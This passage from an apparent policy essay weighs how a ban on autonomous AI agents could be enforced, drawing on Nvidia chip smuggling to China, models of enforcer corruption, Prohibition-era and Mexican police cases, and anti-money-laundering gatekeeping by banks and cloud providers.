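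In Operation Gatekeeper, a smaller investigation based in Houston, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling offences. Prosecutors unsealed the case on 8 December 2025. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that Hsu bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, and that prosecutors believe roughly $50 million worth reached China. The court set his sentencing for February 2026. Prosecutors also charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, in related cases involving more than $30 million worth of seized chips.

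Prosecutors called the chips a military danger on the same day that Trump announced Nvidia could sell H200s to China. Hsu had broken the law by exporting the chips without a licence, but future smugglers could reasonably wonder how long the government would keep treating such exports as a serious crime.

In October 2026 prosecutors charged another Californian, Greg Lui, with smuggling $300 million worth of servers in 2023 and 2024. Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, counts eleven people charged and two guilty pleas in four federal cases by the end of November. The $974 million in the title appears to include the full $160 million from Gatekeeper, although about two-thirds of those chips never reached China.

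Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown publicly what happened to the other 50,000 or so, which might be in China, in storage or somewhere that Nvidia did not check.

American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. The Commerce Department did not add the company to its Entity List until 23 November 2026. Exports to listed firms need a licence, which officials usually refuse. Raj, in *Explained*, notes that the department cited a risk of diversion, which is a weaker claim than saying diversion took place. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that the Justice Department is conducting a criminal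 investigation but has not charged the company.

### Why smuggling pays

Smuggled chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. In one deal it recorded, a broker resold $50 million worth of chips for $103 million. In another, $180 million worth sold for $230 million, a markup of only 28 per cent.

Becker and colleagues' formula for the price of an illegal good shows how much enforcement smugglers could withstand at these markups. Leaving aside punishment and the cost of hiding, a smuggler who sells at 1.5 times the purchase price breaks even when the authorities seize one shipment in three, and one who sells at twice the purchase price breaks even when they seize one in two. Epoch AI's detection rate of 25 per cent does not mean that smugglers lose a quarter of their stock, because investigators often discover a shipment long after the buyer has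 installed it.

The markup on smuggled chips is low for contraband. A kilogram of cocaine sold for about ten times as much in Miami as at export, and Taifun's customers in Europe paid 17 times the Chinese price for CFC-12. Chip smugglers may charge little for the risk they take because they think it is small. Buyers may also refuse to pay more because they can rent chips abroad or use Chinese ones.

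Even a low percentage markup earns a lot of money on goods this expensive. In the Lui case, prosecutors cite an order of 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. Reselling one at 1.5 times that price would bring in an extra $140,000. A group that bought $300 million of servers and sold them at the same markup would make $150 million before expenses. Even if each member demanded millions of dollars to risk 20 years in prison, this would add only a few per cent to the price of each server.

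Chinese law does not forbid the sale of chips that the United States has restricted, so dealers in China can advertise, which is how American journalists found so many of them. The legal risk falls on people outside the country who buy and ship the chips. A ban on autonomous agents would similarly leave sellers free to operate in any country that did not join.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security has little money to police a worldwide trade. Its whole budget for fiscal year 2024 was about $191 million, which paid for licensing as well as enforcement and covered far more than chips. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, contrasts the bureau's limited funding with the hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips in the criminal cases.

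Export licensing has also been weak. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department approved H200 sales to a Chinese firm whose Beijing office appeared vacant and whose owners had links to a fund on the department's blacklist.

### Renting instead of smuggling

A Chinese company can get computing power by renting chips in Malaysia or Singapore and sending its data over the internet. This regulatory arbitrage was safer than smuggling because the Bureau of Industry and Security had long advised that selling computing capacity was not an export. Epoch AI left rented chips out of its estimate for this reason.

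National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips as controls on China tightened. Since October 2023 the rules had banned exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but they did not specify whether this covered chips that a foreign data centre would rent to such a company. In January 2025 the Biden administration planned a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it.

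Chinese companies could also get around the rules through subsidiaries abroad. On 31 May 2026 the bureau confirmed that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have bought chips without licences for 18 months before this, though Trump administration officials disputed that there had ever been a gap in the rules. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

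The November 2026 rule restricts rental directly. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to provide companies headquartered in China and certain other countries with more than a set amount of computing power from advanced American chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the limit equals the capacity of about 750 H100s and that existing providers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Data centres must check who owns their customers, much as banks do. The limit does not apply to systems that recommend products to shoppers or posts to social network users.

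The rule has already had some effect. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. But a court could still overturn part of the rule. The bureau now claims that the 2023 rule always covered rental, which contradicts its earlier advice. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, points out that the bureau had asked Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because officials thought they needed new powers.

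Smaller rentals remain lawful. That limit makes sense if the aim is to stop Chinese companies from training the largest models, which takes many thousands of chips, but it would do much less to stop autonomous agents. If a one-terabyte model needs 13 H100s, then 750 H100s could hold 57 copies, and each copy could run several agents at once. A rental limit meant to enforce a ban on agents would have to be far lower, and data centres would then have to check many more ordinary customers.

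### Cost and delay

The controls have not kept advanced chips out of China. Their defenders can argue that this was never likely, and that the controls are worthwhile because they make computing power scarcer and more expensive. A company that pays twice the normal price gets half as many chips for its money, and the product is worse. Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* quotes an Nvidia spokesman who said that the company does not support or repair restricted products, and that building a data centre from smuggled ones is difficult and risky. Nvidia has an interest in playing down smuggling, but chip failures are a real expense in a system with thousands of chips.

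Uncertainty also hampers Chinese developers, who cannot easily plan a data centre around shipments that customs officers might seize or a lease that Washington might forbid. China has only about 9 per cent of the world's computing power, by Epoch AI's figures, and the best open models, many of them Chinese, are months behind the best closed ones, most of them American. Both facts are consistent with the controls having held China back, but neither proves it, because American companies also started with more money and better access to chips.

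The controls created a protected market for Chinese chipmakers, which is evidence for the opposite view. Mills reports that Chinese companies supplied 41 per cent of China's market for AI servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share fell from about 95 per cent in 2022 to 55 per cent. Better Chinese chips would make smuggling less profitable, just as the new refrigerants made smuggling CFCs less profitable. But the American government wants China to have less computing power, so a good substitute defeats the purpose of the ban.

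The United States has also approved many chip exports to China while restricting others. In about six months, the Commerce Department approved 879,000 chips, almost twice the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved in two years. If Chinese companies had received all the approved chips, they would have had less reason to smuggle, and the controls would have achieved less.

The new licence requirement for five countries will make some established routes harder to use. Coca growers and refrigerant smugglers responded to similar pressure by moving to other countries. The bureau can add more countries to the list and has threatened import restrictions against those that tolerate evasion. Some governments are co-operating. Malaysia plans to tell its data centres not to host or serve Megaspeed and the other newly listed firms, according to NextShark.

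### Checking where a chip is

Several members of Congress want to require location verification for advanced AI chips. The proposed Chip Security Act would do this and make companies report diverted chips. Business Standard reported in late November that Congress might include the Act in the annual defence bill, which it expected to pass in December.

One way to verify a chip's location is to measure how quickly it responds to a message. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from Singapore and cannot be in mainland China. Each chip would sign its responses with a secret key so that another machine could not respond in its place. A slow response is only weak evidence that a chip has been moved,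 because network congestion can also cause delay, but inspectors would have a reason to visit if a chip never responded quickly enough.

Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip is in. The software is optional for customers, and Nvidia has opposed making verification compulsory. An optional check does little to stop smuggling, because smugglers would not switch it on. Compulsory checks would make it much easier for Nvidia to keep track of its products after selling them, which its supporters argue it cannot do for every product.

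If such checks had been compulsory from the start, Megaspeed could have shown where its missing chips were, and dummy servers could not have passed them. The checks would not catch someone who extracted a chip's key, and they might never cover chips already in China. They also would not prevent rental, because rented chips stay where their owners say they are.

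## Do the profits of a banned trade corrupt the people who enforce the ban?

Export licences, customs checks and inspections all depend on honest officials. A violator has reason to bribe an inspector to leave a violation out of the report, and the more profitable the banned trade, the larger the bribe the violator can offer. Firms can also weaken enforcement legally, for example by lobbying for exemptions or hiring the officials who police them. Both bribery and legal influence can lead to capture, in which an enforcement body serves the interests of those it is meant to police.

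### The price of looking away

Suppose an inspector discovers a firm running an illegal agent, which carries a $10 million fine. If the inspector takes a bribe to keep quiet, there is a one-in-ten chance that someone finds out. The firm would then pay the fine, and the inspector would lose a job and pension worth $1 million. The inspector's expected loss is therefore $100,000, and the firm's expected saving, before paying the bribe, is $9 million, so both gain from any bribe between those two amounts.

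If the legislature doubles the fine, the largest bribe worth paying rises to $18 million, while the smallest bribe worth taking stays at $100,000. Investigating bribery more thoroughly lowers the largest and raises the smallest. But with the original fine, investigators would have to discover ten out of every eleven bribes before no bribe was worth both paying and taking.

In *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, Polinsky and Shavell (2001) show that higher fines can still deter people when inspectors are corrupt. If inspectors settle for half the fine, raising it from $10,000 to $20,000 raises the bribe from $5,000 to $10,000, which is what offenders would have paid under the old fine with honest inspectors. Raising the fine stops working once it equals everything the offender owns.

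Corruption weakens deterrence more when inspectors extort innocent people as well as taking bribes from offenders. In Polinsky and Shavell's main example, offenders have an 11 per cent chance of detection and the fine is $10,000, so honest enforcement deters anyone who would gain less than $1,100 from the offence. If inspectors accept $7,000 to keep quiet, the expected cost of offending falls to $770. If they also extort $7,000 from some innocent people by threatening to frame them, obeying the law has an expected cost of $231. The expected cost of offending is then only $539 more than that of obeying, about half the original $1,100.

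Framing a company would probably be easier under a ban on agents than under a ban on heroin, because no clear line separates agents from permitted services. An inspector could threaten to classify a lawful service as an agent, and its owner might pay a bribe to avoid years in court.

### Paying officials enough to fear dismissal

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed making the job too valuable to risk. Olken (2017), in *Corruption Lecture*, gives their condition as

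w − v = b(1 − p)/p

Here w is the official's pay, v is what the official could earn elsewhere, b is the bribe on offer and p is the chance of getting caught taking it. The official's pay must exceed v by the amount of the bribe if p is one half, and by nine times the bribe if p is one in ten. At one in ten, an official who could collect $50,000 a year in bribes would need to earn $450,000 a year more than in another job. No ordinary public salary would be enough to offset the multimillion-dollar bribes in the example of the illegal agent.

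Becker and Stigler suggested recovering the cost of these salaries by selling the jobs. A recruit would pay an entry fee equal to the salary premium and earn it back by staying honest. Olken points out that a government that collected large entry fees would be tempted to dismiss honest officials and sell their jobs again.

Evidence from hospitals in Buenos Aires supports a weaker version of the theory. The city began a crackdown on corrupt purchasing in 1996. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), in *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption*, found that the prices hospitals paid for basic supplies fell by 15 per cent in the first nine months, then rose but stayed 10 per cent below their old level. During the strictest monitoring, purchasing officers' pay made no clear difference to prices. After monitoring eased, a hospital whose officer earned 10 per cent more, relative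 to pay in other jobs, paid about 2.5 per cent less for supplies than its earlier prices would have suggested.

Good pay seems to reduce corruption when officials have some chance of getting caught, but not when they feel completely safe or closely watched. U4's *Pay for honesty*, a policy brief that draws on related research, also concludes that raising salaries is likely to fail where officials expect to go unpunished. It recommends combining better pay with audits and prosecutions.

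### Silver or lead

Colombian drug cartels offered judges and other officials a choice of *plata o plomo*, silver or lead, meaning a bribe or a bullet. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) adds threats to the theory of bribery. If an official would need at least $100,000 to accept the risk and guilt of a corrupt deal, a criminal group that can only pay must offer that much. If the group can also threaten harm that the official would pay $60,000 to avoid, it need offer only $40,000. Small bribes are therefore not evidence that officials are hard to corrupt.

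The official in this example ends up $60,000 worse off either way. An official who refuses suffers the punishment, and one who accepts gets a $40,000 bribe at a cost of $100,000. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that threats drive able people away from public office and make corruption more common, because groups with less to gain can afford to bribe officials.

By one count, 1,600 of Colombia's 4,500 judges had received death threats. When court employees went on strike in 1989, they asked for bulletproof vests and armoured cars instead of better pay. In June 2002 the FARC, a guerrilla group that profited from drugs, demanded that 463 mayors resign. Within two months it had killed two mayors, and 222 of the 463 had resigned. The FARC also had political aims, so drug profits explain only part of this campaign.

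Threats also complicate the case for higher salaries. In *Plata y Plomo*, Pulejo and Querubín (2023) find that better-paid politicians are more likely to prevent corruption in public contracts, but that criminal groups then use more violence against them. They attribute the improvement to politicians behaving differently in office, and find no sign that higher pay attracted more honest candidates.

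People who sell illegal software would probably be less violent than drug cartels. But Dal Bó and colleagues also count lawsuits and smear campaigns as threats, and a rich company could use both against an inspector.

### Sixteen hundred dismissals

When Prohibition began in 1920, the US government recruited a new staff of agents to enforce it. Of the 943 agents in service that July, 839 earned between $1,200 and $2,000 a year. Politicians could give the jobs to their supporters, because the law exempted agents from civil-service rules. A federal inquiry, the Wickersham Commission, later counted 17,972 appointments to the prohibition service up to June 1930 and 1,604 dismissals for cause, about one for every eleven appointments. The grounds included bribery, extortion, theft, forgery and perjury.

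The commission's annual figures cover the whole service, including clerks:

| Fiscal year | Employees at year's end | Dismissed for cause | Dismissals as share of employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 2,285 | 194 | 8.5% |
| 1924 | 3,261 | 159 | 4.9% |
| 1927 | 3,981 | 196 | 4.9% |
| 1928 | 3,846 | 197 | 5.1% |
| 1929 | 4,325 | 98 | 2.3% |
| 1930 | 4,386 | 85 | 1.9% |

Not every dismissal involved a bribe, but the figures probably understate corruption. The commission warned that they include only misconduct that someone discovered and could prove. They also leave out the Customs Service, the Coast Guard and other agencies that helped enforce the ban. In another part of its report, available in the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy, the commission blamed much of Prohibition's unpopularity on the agents' reputation as unfit for the job.

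Dismissals fell by half after Congress put the agents under civil-service rules in 1927. Existing staff had to sit an examination, which 59 per cent failed, and replacing them took until the end of 1929. The service also began to train agents, and by 1930 it paid recruits $2,300 a year. The commission credited the reform with improving the force and winning more trust from judges and prosecutors. The fall in dismissals fits that view, but agents may also have become better at hiding bribes. Nobody can separate the effects of merit hiring, training and pay, because all three changed at about the same time.

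### The minister and the cartel

In Mexico, corruption reached the top of the security forces. Genaro García Luna led the federal police and then served from 2006 to 2012 as secretary of public security, the country's highest law-enforcement post. In February 2023, a Brooklyn jury convicted him on all five counts, including conspiracy to import cocaine (US Drug Enforcement Administration, 2023). A judge sentenced him to 460 months in prison and fined him $2 million. Prosecutors said he took millions of dollars from the Sinaloa cartel and helped it move more than a million kilograms of cocaine to the United States (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, *Ex-Mexican Secretary of Public Security Genaro Garcia Luna Sentenced*).

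These bribes were small compared with the profits they protected. Even a hypothetical $100 million in bribes, spread over a million kilograms, would have come to $100 a kilogram. Caulkins and Reuter put the Miami price at around $15,000 a kilogram, so the bribes would have been less than 1 per cent of the price. Traffickers could have paid officials far more and still made money.

In return, prosecutors said, García Luna gave the cartel information about investigations and rival cartels, and safe passage for its drugs, as CBS News reported. The DEA gave him several awards during his career, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). Arrests and seizures are poor evidence that an agency is honest, because a corrupt police chief can still make many arrests when the cartel that bribes him gains from the pursuit of its rivals.

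García Luna is appealing. His lawyers say witnesses lied and prosecutors withheld evidence, and the appeals court scheduled a hearing for the second week of November 2026, according to Infobae's *Ya hay nueva fecha para audiencia para Genaro García Luna en Nueva York* (2026). El Horizonte's *EUA pide rechazar apelación de García Luna por narcotráfico* (2026) reports that prosecutors defended the verdict by pointing to more than 25 witnesses. Nine of them were cooperating with the government, and cooperating witnesses often hope for shorter sentences.

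Another senior officer, federal police commander Iván Reyes Arzate, admitted taking a bribe to help a different cartel ship cocaine and received a ten-year prison sentence, according to the DEA's *Former Mexican Federal Police Commander Sentenced to 10 Years' Imprisonment* (2022).

### Influence within the law

A legal industry can influence its regulators in other ways, such as lobbying, which software companies and banks used against the encryption export rules. Lobbying can improve a law, because companies often know more than officials about what a rule will cost. But the developers of AI services would be the main source of technical advice on a ban on agents, and many would profit from a narrow definition of an agent.

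The prospect of a job in industry can also influence inspectors. An inspector who hopes to join an AI company may avoid offending it, or may enforce the ban more aggressively, because a record of winning difficult cases could make the inspector more valuable to a company that needs a good defence. Promotions within an agency can also reward toughness. Kalmenovitz (2020) assembled records on every enforcement lawyer at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, from 2002 to 2017, and found that lawyers with heavier caseloads won promotion faster and more often. However, abler lawyers may have both handled more cases and earned more promotions, and an agency that rewards the number of cases may encourage its staff to pursue easy targets.

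An agency's budget can also give it a reason to keep a banned trade going. A programme that Congress created in 1984 lets American police departments keep up to 80 per cent of the proceeds from property seized in some joint cases with federal agencies. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a theoretical paper on paying enforcers for each detection, explains that strong deterrence reduces the enforcer's income because it leaves fewer violators to catch.

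Suppose an agency earns $10,000 for each violator it catches. If it catches a tenth of violators, 1,000 people break the law, and the agency earns $1 million from the 100 it catches. If it catches half, only 100 people take the risk, and the agency earns $500,000 from the 50 it catches. The agency earns more when enforcement is weak, even if nobody in it takes a bribe. Defenders of such funding can reply that it costs taxpayers less and gives the police a reason to pursue traffickers' money.

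An exemption that the regulated parties help to write may be the most durable form of lawful influence. One example is the whaling treaty's clause on research permits. Japan's government issued these permits to its own whalers, so they could keep hunting without bribing an inspector.

### Audits, rewards and rotation

The best experimental evidence on outside audits comes from road building in Indonesian villages. Olken told a randomly chosen group of villages that government auditors were certain to inspect their projects, while other villages faced the usual 4 per cent chance. To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads, estimated what the materials and labour should have cost, and compared these estimates with the villages' accounts.

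About 28 per cent of reported spending on roads was missing in the ordinary villages, and 19 per cent in the villages that expected an audit. Estimates of the reduction ranged from 5 to 9 percentage points depending on the statistical method, and the smallest was not statistically significant. Estimates that included smaller projects built alongside the roads were more consistent, at about 9 points.

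Village officials who were certain to be audited could still escape punishment. Auditors found problems in 90 per cent of the villages they visited, but these were mostly missing receipts and irregular tenders, which did not prove theft. The auditors' scores broadly matched those of Olken's independent engineers, so the auditors were probably not wholly corrupt. Officials also became more likely to give relatives paid work on the projects, a practice the auditors did not check. Auditors of an AI inspectorate might similarly find incomplete logs without being able to prove that an inspector had ignored a banned agent.

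A government can also reward enforcers for reporting violations. Becker and Stigler went further and favoured private enforcement, in which the enforcer keeps the whole fine and so has no reason to accept a smaller bribe. Landes and Posner replied in *The Private Enforcement of Law* that private enforcement is clearly better in fewer areas than Becker and Stigler believed.

Polinsky and Shavell's formulas show that large rewards can tempt inspectors to frame innocent people. Suppose the fine for the offence is $10,000, the offender and the inspector each face another $10,000 fine for bribery, and investigators discover one bribe in ten. A reward of at least $8,000 would stop bribery. But if inspectors who frame innocent people face the same fine and the same odds of being caught, any reward above $1,111 makes framing profitable. The government would have to tolerate either bribery or framing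 unless it got better at detecting one of them. Rewards for outside informants, such as the fund that Chinese refrigerant makers set up, carry a similar risk of false accusations, although an informant can't impose a penalty alone.

Rotating inspectors between districts can make bribery harder. No court will enforce a corrupt bargain, so an inspector who has taken a bribe can come back and demand another. Polinsky and Shavell note that a violator who expects this may refuse to pay, unless the inspector has a reputation for keeping such bargains. Inspectors who move often have less time to build one. But rapid turnover can also encourage corruption, because an official who expects to leave soon has little to lose from dismissal. The prohibition service remained corrupt even though it replaced about 40 per cent of its enforcement staff in an average year.

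Corruption is also harder to remove once it is common. Olken describes a model in which an official's chance of getting caught equals the share of colleagues who are honest. If the bribe equals the pay premium of the job, an honest official is tempted only when more than half the agency is corrupt. If the bribe is four times the premium, that threshold falls to one-fifth. A more profitable trade can therefore lead to general corruption in an agency where fewer officials are corrupt to begin with. In this model, a temporary crackdown can reduce corruption permanently if it pushes the corrupt share below the threshold.

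The profits of banned trades may have corrupted Hong Kong's police. In the 1960s and early 1970s many officers took regular payments from drug dealers, gambling dens and brothels. In 1973 a senior officer under investigation fled to Britain, and the next year the government created the Independent Commission Against Corruption, which was separate from the police and answered directly to the governor. Police officers broke into its offices in 1977, and the governor responded with a partial amnesty for older offences. Even so, the organised collection of bribes largely ended. Admirers credit the commission's independence, but it may also have helped that Hong Kong was small and that its governor did not need the support of voters or the police to stay in office.

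### An enforcer who wants the product

In the bribery models, officials want money and fear punishment, but have no use for the banned product. That assumption is reasonable for heroin, which would not help a detective solve cases. But an autonomous agent might help an inspectorate search financial records, follow suspects online or find other illegal agents. A police force or army might also want one for its own work.

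An inspector who could use a firm's banned agent might let it keep running without a bribe. In the example of the $10 million fine, the inspector needed more than $100,000 to cover the expected loss from taking part. If access to the agent was worth $150,000 to the inspector, it would cover that loss without any payment from the firm. Investigators would then find no unexplained money. If the whole agency benefited, the inspector's superiors might approve the arrangement, which would make dismissal less of a threat. Soviet fisheries officials similarly tolerated illegal whaling that helped to meet the plan.

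The agency could also seek a legal exemption, arguing that it cannot catch autonomous agents without using them. That might be correct, though inspectors would have little need for banned agents if AI services can contain dangerous ones, as Drexler hopes. But if services are not good enough, refusing the exemption would leave inspectors with weaker tools than the people they pursue, while granting it would give autonomous agents to the body responsible for preventing them. An exempt agency might enforce the ban vigorously against everyone else, since it would gain from being the only user.

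## Can banks and other intermediaries enforce a ban?

Governments need fewer inspectors if private firms police their own customers. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asks when the law should punish people who were neither the main offenders nor the main beneficiaries but could have prevented the offence, such as accountants whose clients commit fraud. Banks are the main example today, because most profitable crimes require collecting, moving and spending money.

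A gatekeeper is usually easier to deter than the violator because the gatekeeper gains less from the violation. Suppose an illegal agent earns its owner $5 million a year and runs on rented computers that bring the cloud provider a profit of $20,000. If the authorities discover one violation in ten, they need a fine of more than $50 million to deter the owner, but just over $200,000 will deter the provider. The provider also has a known address, and it has a lawful business to lose.

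However, the provider has to find the violator among its lawful customers. If one customer in 10,000 runs an illegal agent and each check costs $50, the provider spends $500,000 for every violator it finds, even if the checks catch every violator. Honest customers pay most of this cost through higher prices.

### How banks check their customers

The American anti-money-laundering system began with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which made banks keep records and report cash transactions above $10,000. Banks and civil-liberties groups challenged the law, but the Supreme Court upheld it. *Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024) describes how Congress kept expanding the system, first to fight drugs and then, after the attacks of September 2001, to fight terrorism.

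When a customer opens an account, the bank checks the customer's identity and, if the customer is a company, finds out who ultimately owns or controls it, since launderers often hide behind shell companies. The bank also asks what the account is for and rates how risky the customer seems.

Software then looks for transactions that don't fit. A café that deposits $3,000 a week would attract no attention, but one that deposits $9,500 every day might, because launderers often split up their cash to stay below the $10,000 limit. Splitting cash for this purpose is itself a crime.

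An employee reviews each alert. If the transaction still looks wrong, the bank sends a suspicious-activity report to a government office, which in the United States is the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The bank must not tell the customer, and the law protects it from lawsuits over the report. The bank may also close the account. Police use the reports to start investigations or to learn more about people they already suspect.

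Launderers could avoid all this by moving their money to a country with weaker rules. To prevent that, the G7 group of rich countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. It publishes 40 recommendations, which governments write into national law. Assessors from other countries then visit and grade both the laws and how well they work. FATF can put countries that do badly on a public list, though it cannot fine them. Foreign banks treat customers from listed countries with more suspicion, which makes trade and borrowing harder.

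### How much dirty money the rules stop

*Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (2011), a report by the United Nations drugs office (UNODC), estimated that criminals had about $1.6 trillion available to launder through the financial system in 2009. It estimated that authorities seized or froze much less than 1 per cent of this, probably around 0.2 per cent, which would be about $3.2 billion.

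*Anti-money laundering* (Pol 2020) calculates that rules against money laundering affect less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances. A passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) puts the amount authorities recover at about $3 billion a year, out of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds. Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated in 2016 that authorities in the EU confiscated 1.1 per cent of criminal profits.

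The estimates of total criminal income are weak. The economist Ferwerda explains that they rely heavily on expert judgement, and that one influential model used a survey of fraud experts to which only 10 per cent replied. Pol himself warns that the data are poorly validated. But even if criminals made a tenth of what he assumes, authorities would recover only 1 per cent of it.

Pol puts the cost of compliance at more than $300 billion a year, about a hundred times what authorities recover. Moneyness' *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023), a blog essay, objects that this comparison leaves out the rules' main benefit, making crime more expensive. It cites a study of six Dutch operations that smuggled drug money to Colombia between 2003 and 2011. They typically packed €300,000 in 500-euro notes into a courier's suitcase. Changing small notes into large ones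 cost 3 per cent, the courier took another 2 or 3 per cent, and total costs were 10 to 15 per cent. A bank transfer of the same sum would have cost about 0.5 per cent, or €1,500 instead of at least €30,000.

These six operations show what smuggling cost people who avoided the banks, but not how many traffickers used a bank. The extra cost is also modest compared with the profits. Laundering fees made up only 2 to 4 per cent of the 1990 cocaine price in Caulkins and Reuter's breakdown. A business whose illegal agents earned several times what they cost to run could pay a 15 per cent fee and still make a profit.

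Pol's figures imply that lawful businesses spend about 10 cents on compliance for every dollar that criminals make. UNODC cites research that found drug abuse costs society about twice what traffickers earn. If other crimes did as much harm per dollar, the rules would cover their cost by preventing $150 billion of crime a year, or 5 per cent of Pol's total. Nobody has shown that the rules prevent that much. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025), in *No Country for Dirty Money?*, found that FATF assessments increased the detection of laundering cases by 31 per cent but had no measurable effect on drug trafficking, human trafficking or fraud. They measured the effect of extra pressure on governments, so the basic rules may still deter some crime. Judge and Kashyap think the American system is clearly better than no rules but falls far short of what is possible.

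### HSBC, Binance and TD Bank

Intermediaries often fail to enforce bans because they make money from the customers they are supposed to refuse, or save money by not checking them. In December 2012 HSBC, a British bank, agreed to pay $1.9 billion after drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through it. HSBC had put Mexico in its lowest risk category, and its American arm failed to monitor more than $670 billion in transfers from its Mexican arm. Traffickers in Mexico deposited cash in boxes made to fit the tellers' windows. Prosecutors charged no executives and agreed to drop the charges against the bank if it kept to the terms of the settlement for five years. British officials had warned that a conviction could disturb the financial system.

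Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, had more to gain from ignoring the rules, because easy access helped it attract customers. For years, many of them could trade after giving only an email address. FinCEN had said in 2013 that existing rules covered virtual currencies, but Judge and Kashyap believe that compliance stayed low for years because officials did little to enforce those rules. Binance never sent FinCEN a suspicious-activity report, although the agency later identified more than 100,000 suspicious transactions. In November 2023 the company pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, served four months in prison, and President Trump pardoned him in 2025.

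TD Bank, a Canadian bank, pleaded guilty in a money-laundering case in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Executives had held down compliance spending while its American branches grew. Between January 2018 and April 2024, its automatic monitoring did not cover $18.3 trillion of transactions, 92 per cent of the total by value. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank, and one of them gave employees gift cards for their help. Regulators also capped the size of TD's American retail business, which may hurt the bank more than the fine.

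The authorities caught all three companies, but only after years of violations. HSBC's case also suggests that although a few large gatekeepers are easy to watch, a government may not dare to close one. It might also hesitate to shut down a cloud provider that hospitals and ministries depend on.

### Over-reporting and lost accounts

Harsh penalties make gatekeepers more careful, but they also encourage useless reports. Suppose a bank expects a $10 million fine if it fails to report a launderer whom the police later catch, and a report costs $100 to write. The bank saves money by reporting anyone with more than a one-in-100,000 chance of being a launderer the police will catch. Nearly all of its reports would then be about innocent people.

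American firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In a survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, the median bank heard back from law enforcement on about 4 per cent of its 2017 reports. This figure understates the reports' usefulness, because investigators do not always tell a bank when they use one. In Germany, regulators urged firms to report quickly without examining cases in detail, and the office that receives the reports could no longer process them properly.

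Refusing a customer can be cheaper for a bank than monitoring one. If a money-transfer company brings the bank $500 of profit a year and has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $10 million fine, the expected fine is $1,000, so the bank is better off closing the account. In 2013 Barclays, a British bank, tried to close the account of Dahabshiil, the largest company sending money to Somalia, where many families depend on relatives abroad. Dahabshiil had to go to court to keep the account open for a while longer.

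Judge and Kashyap argue that a government ultimately has to trade off effective enforcement, civil liberties and access to banking, though they believe the American system could improve on all three before facing that trade-off. They note that tighter checks on banks pushed dirty money towards money-transfer businesses, which officials supervise much less closely.

Cloud providers might refuse lawful customers even more often under a ban on agents, because the line between an agent and a permitted service is unclear. A provider that faced a large fine for hosting an agent might turn away small start-ups whose software it did not have time to examine. Van Loo (*The New Gatekeepers*, 2020) warns that private enforcers can acquire wide powers without being accountable to anyone, although he also thinks they can help regulators who lack resources.

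### How spammers lost their banks

The best evidence in favour of enforcement through intermediaries comes from research on spam. For *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) collected nearly a billion links from spam emails over three months in 2010. The links led to sites selling medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. The researchers placed more than 100 orders and traced the payments they could. Three banks served the sellers of more than 95 per cent of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Because the researchers did not buy from every site, this figure assumes that sites in the same sales network used the same bank. Their purchases nearly always confirmed this.

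Other parts of the business were concentrated too. Almost 40 per cent of the advertised web addresses came from a single registrar, a company that sells them. But a spammer could buy a new address for less than a dollar, whereas opening a new account to accept card payments took days or weeks. When the researchers ordered again over the next four months, they found only one bank they had not seen before.

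In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) studied what happened when brand owners began to target these accounts. A brand owner would buy a counterfeit product, use the payment record to identify the seller's bank, and complain to Visa or Mastercard, which could fine the bank or eventually expel it. In nearly every case, the seller's account disappeared within 30 days. The seller also risked losing money the bank had held back to cover refunds, often more than $1 million.

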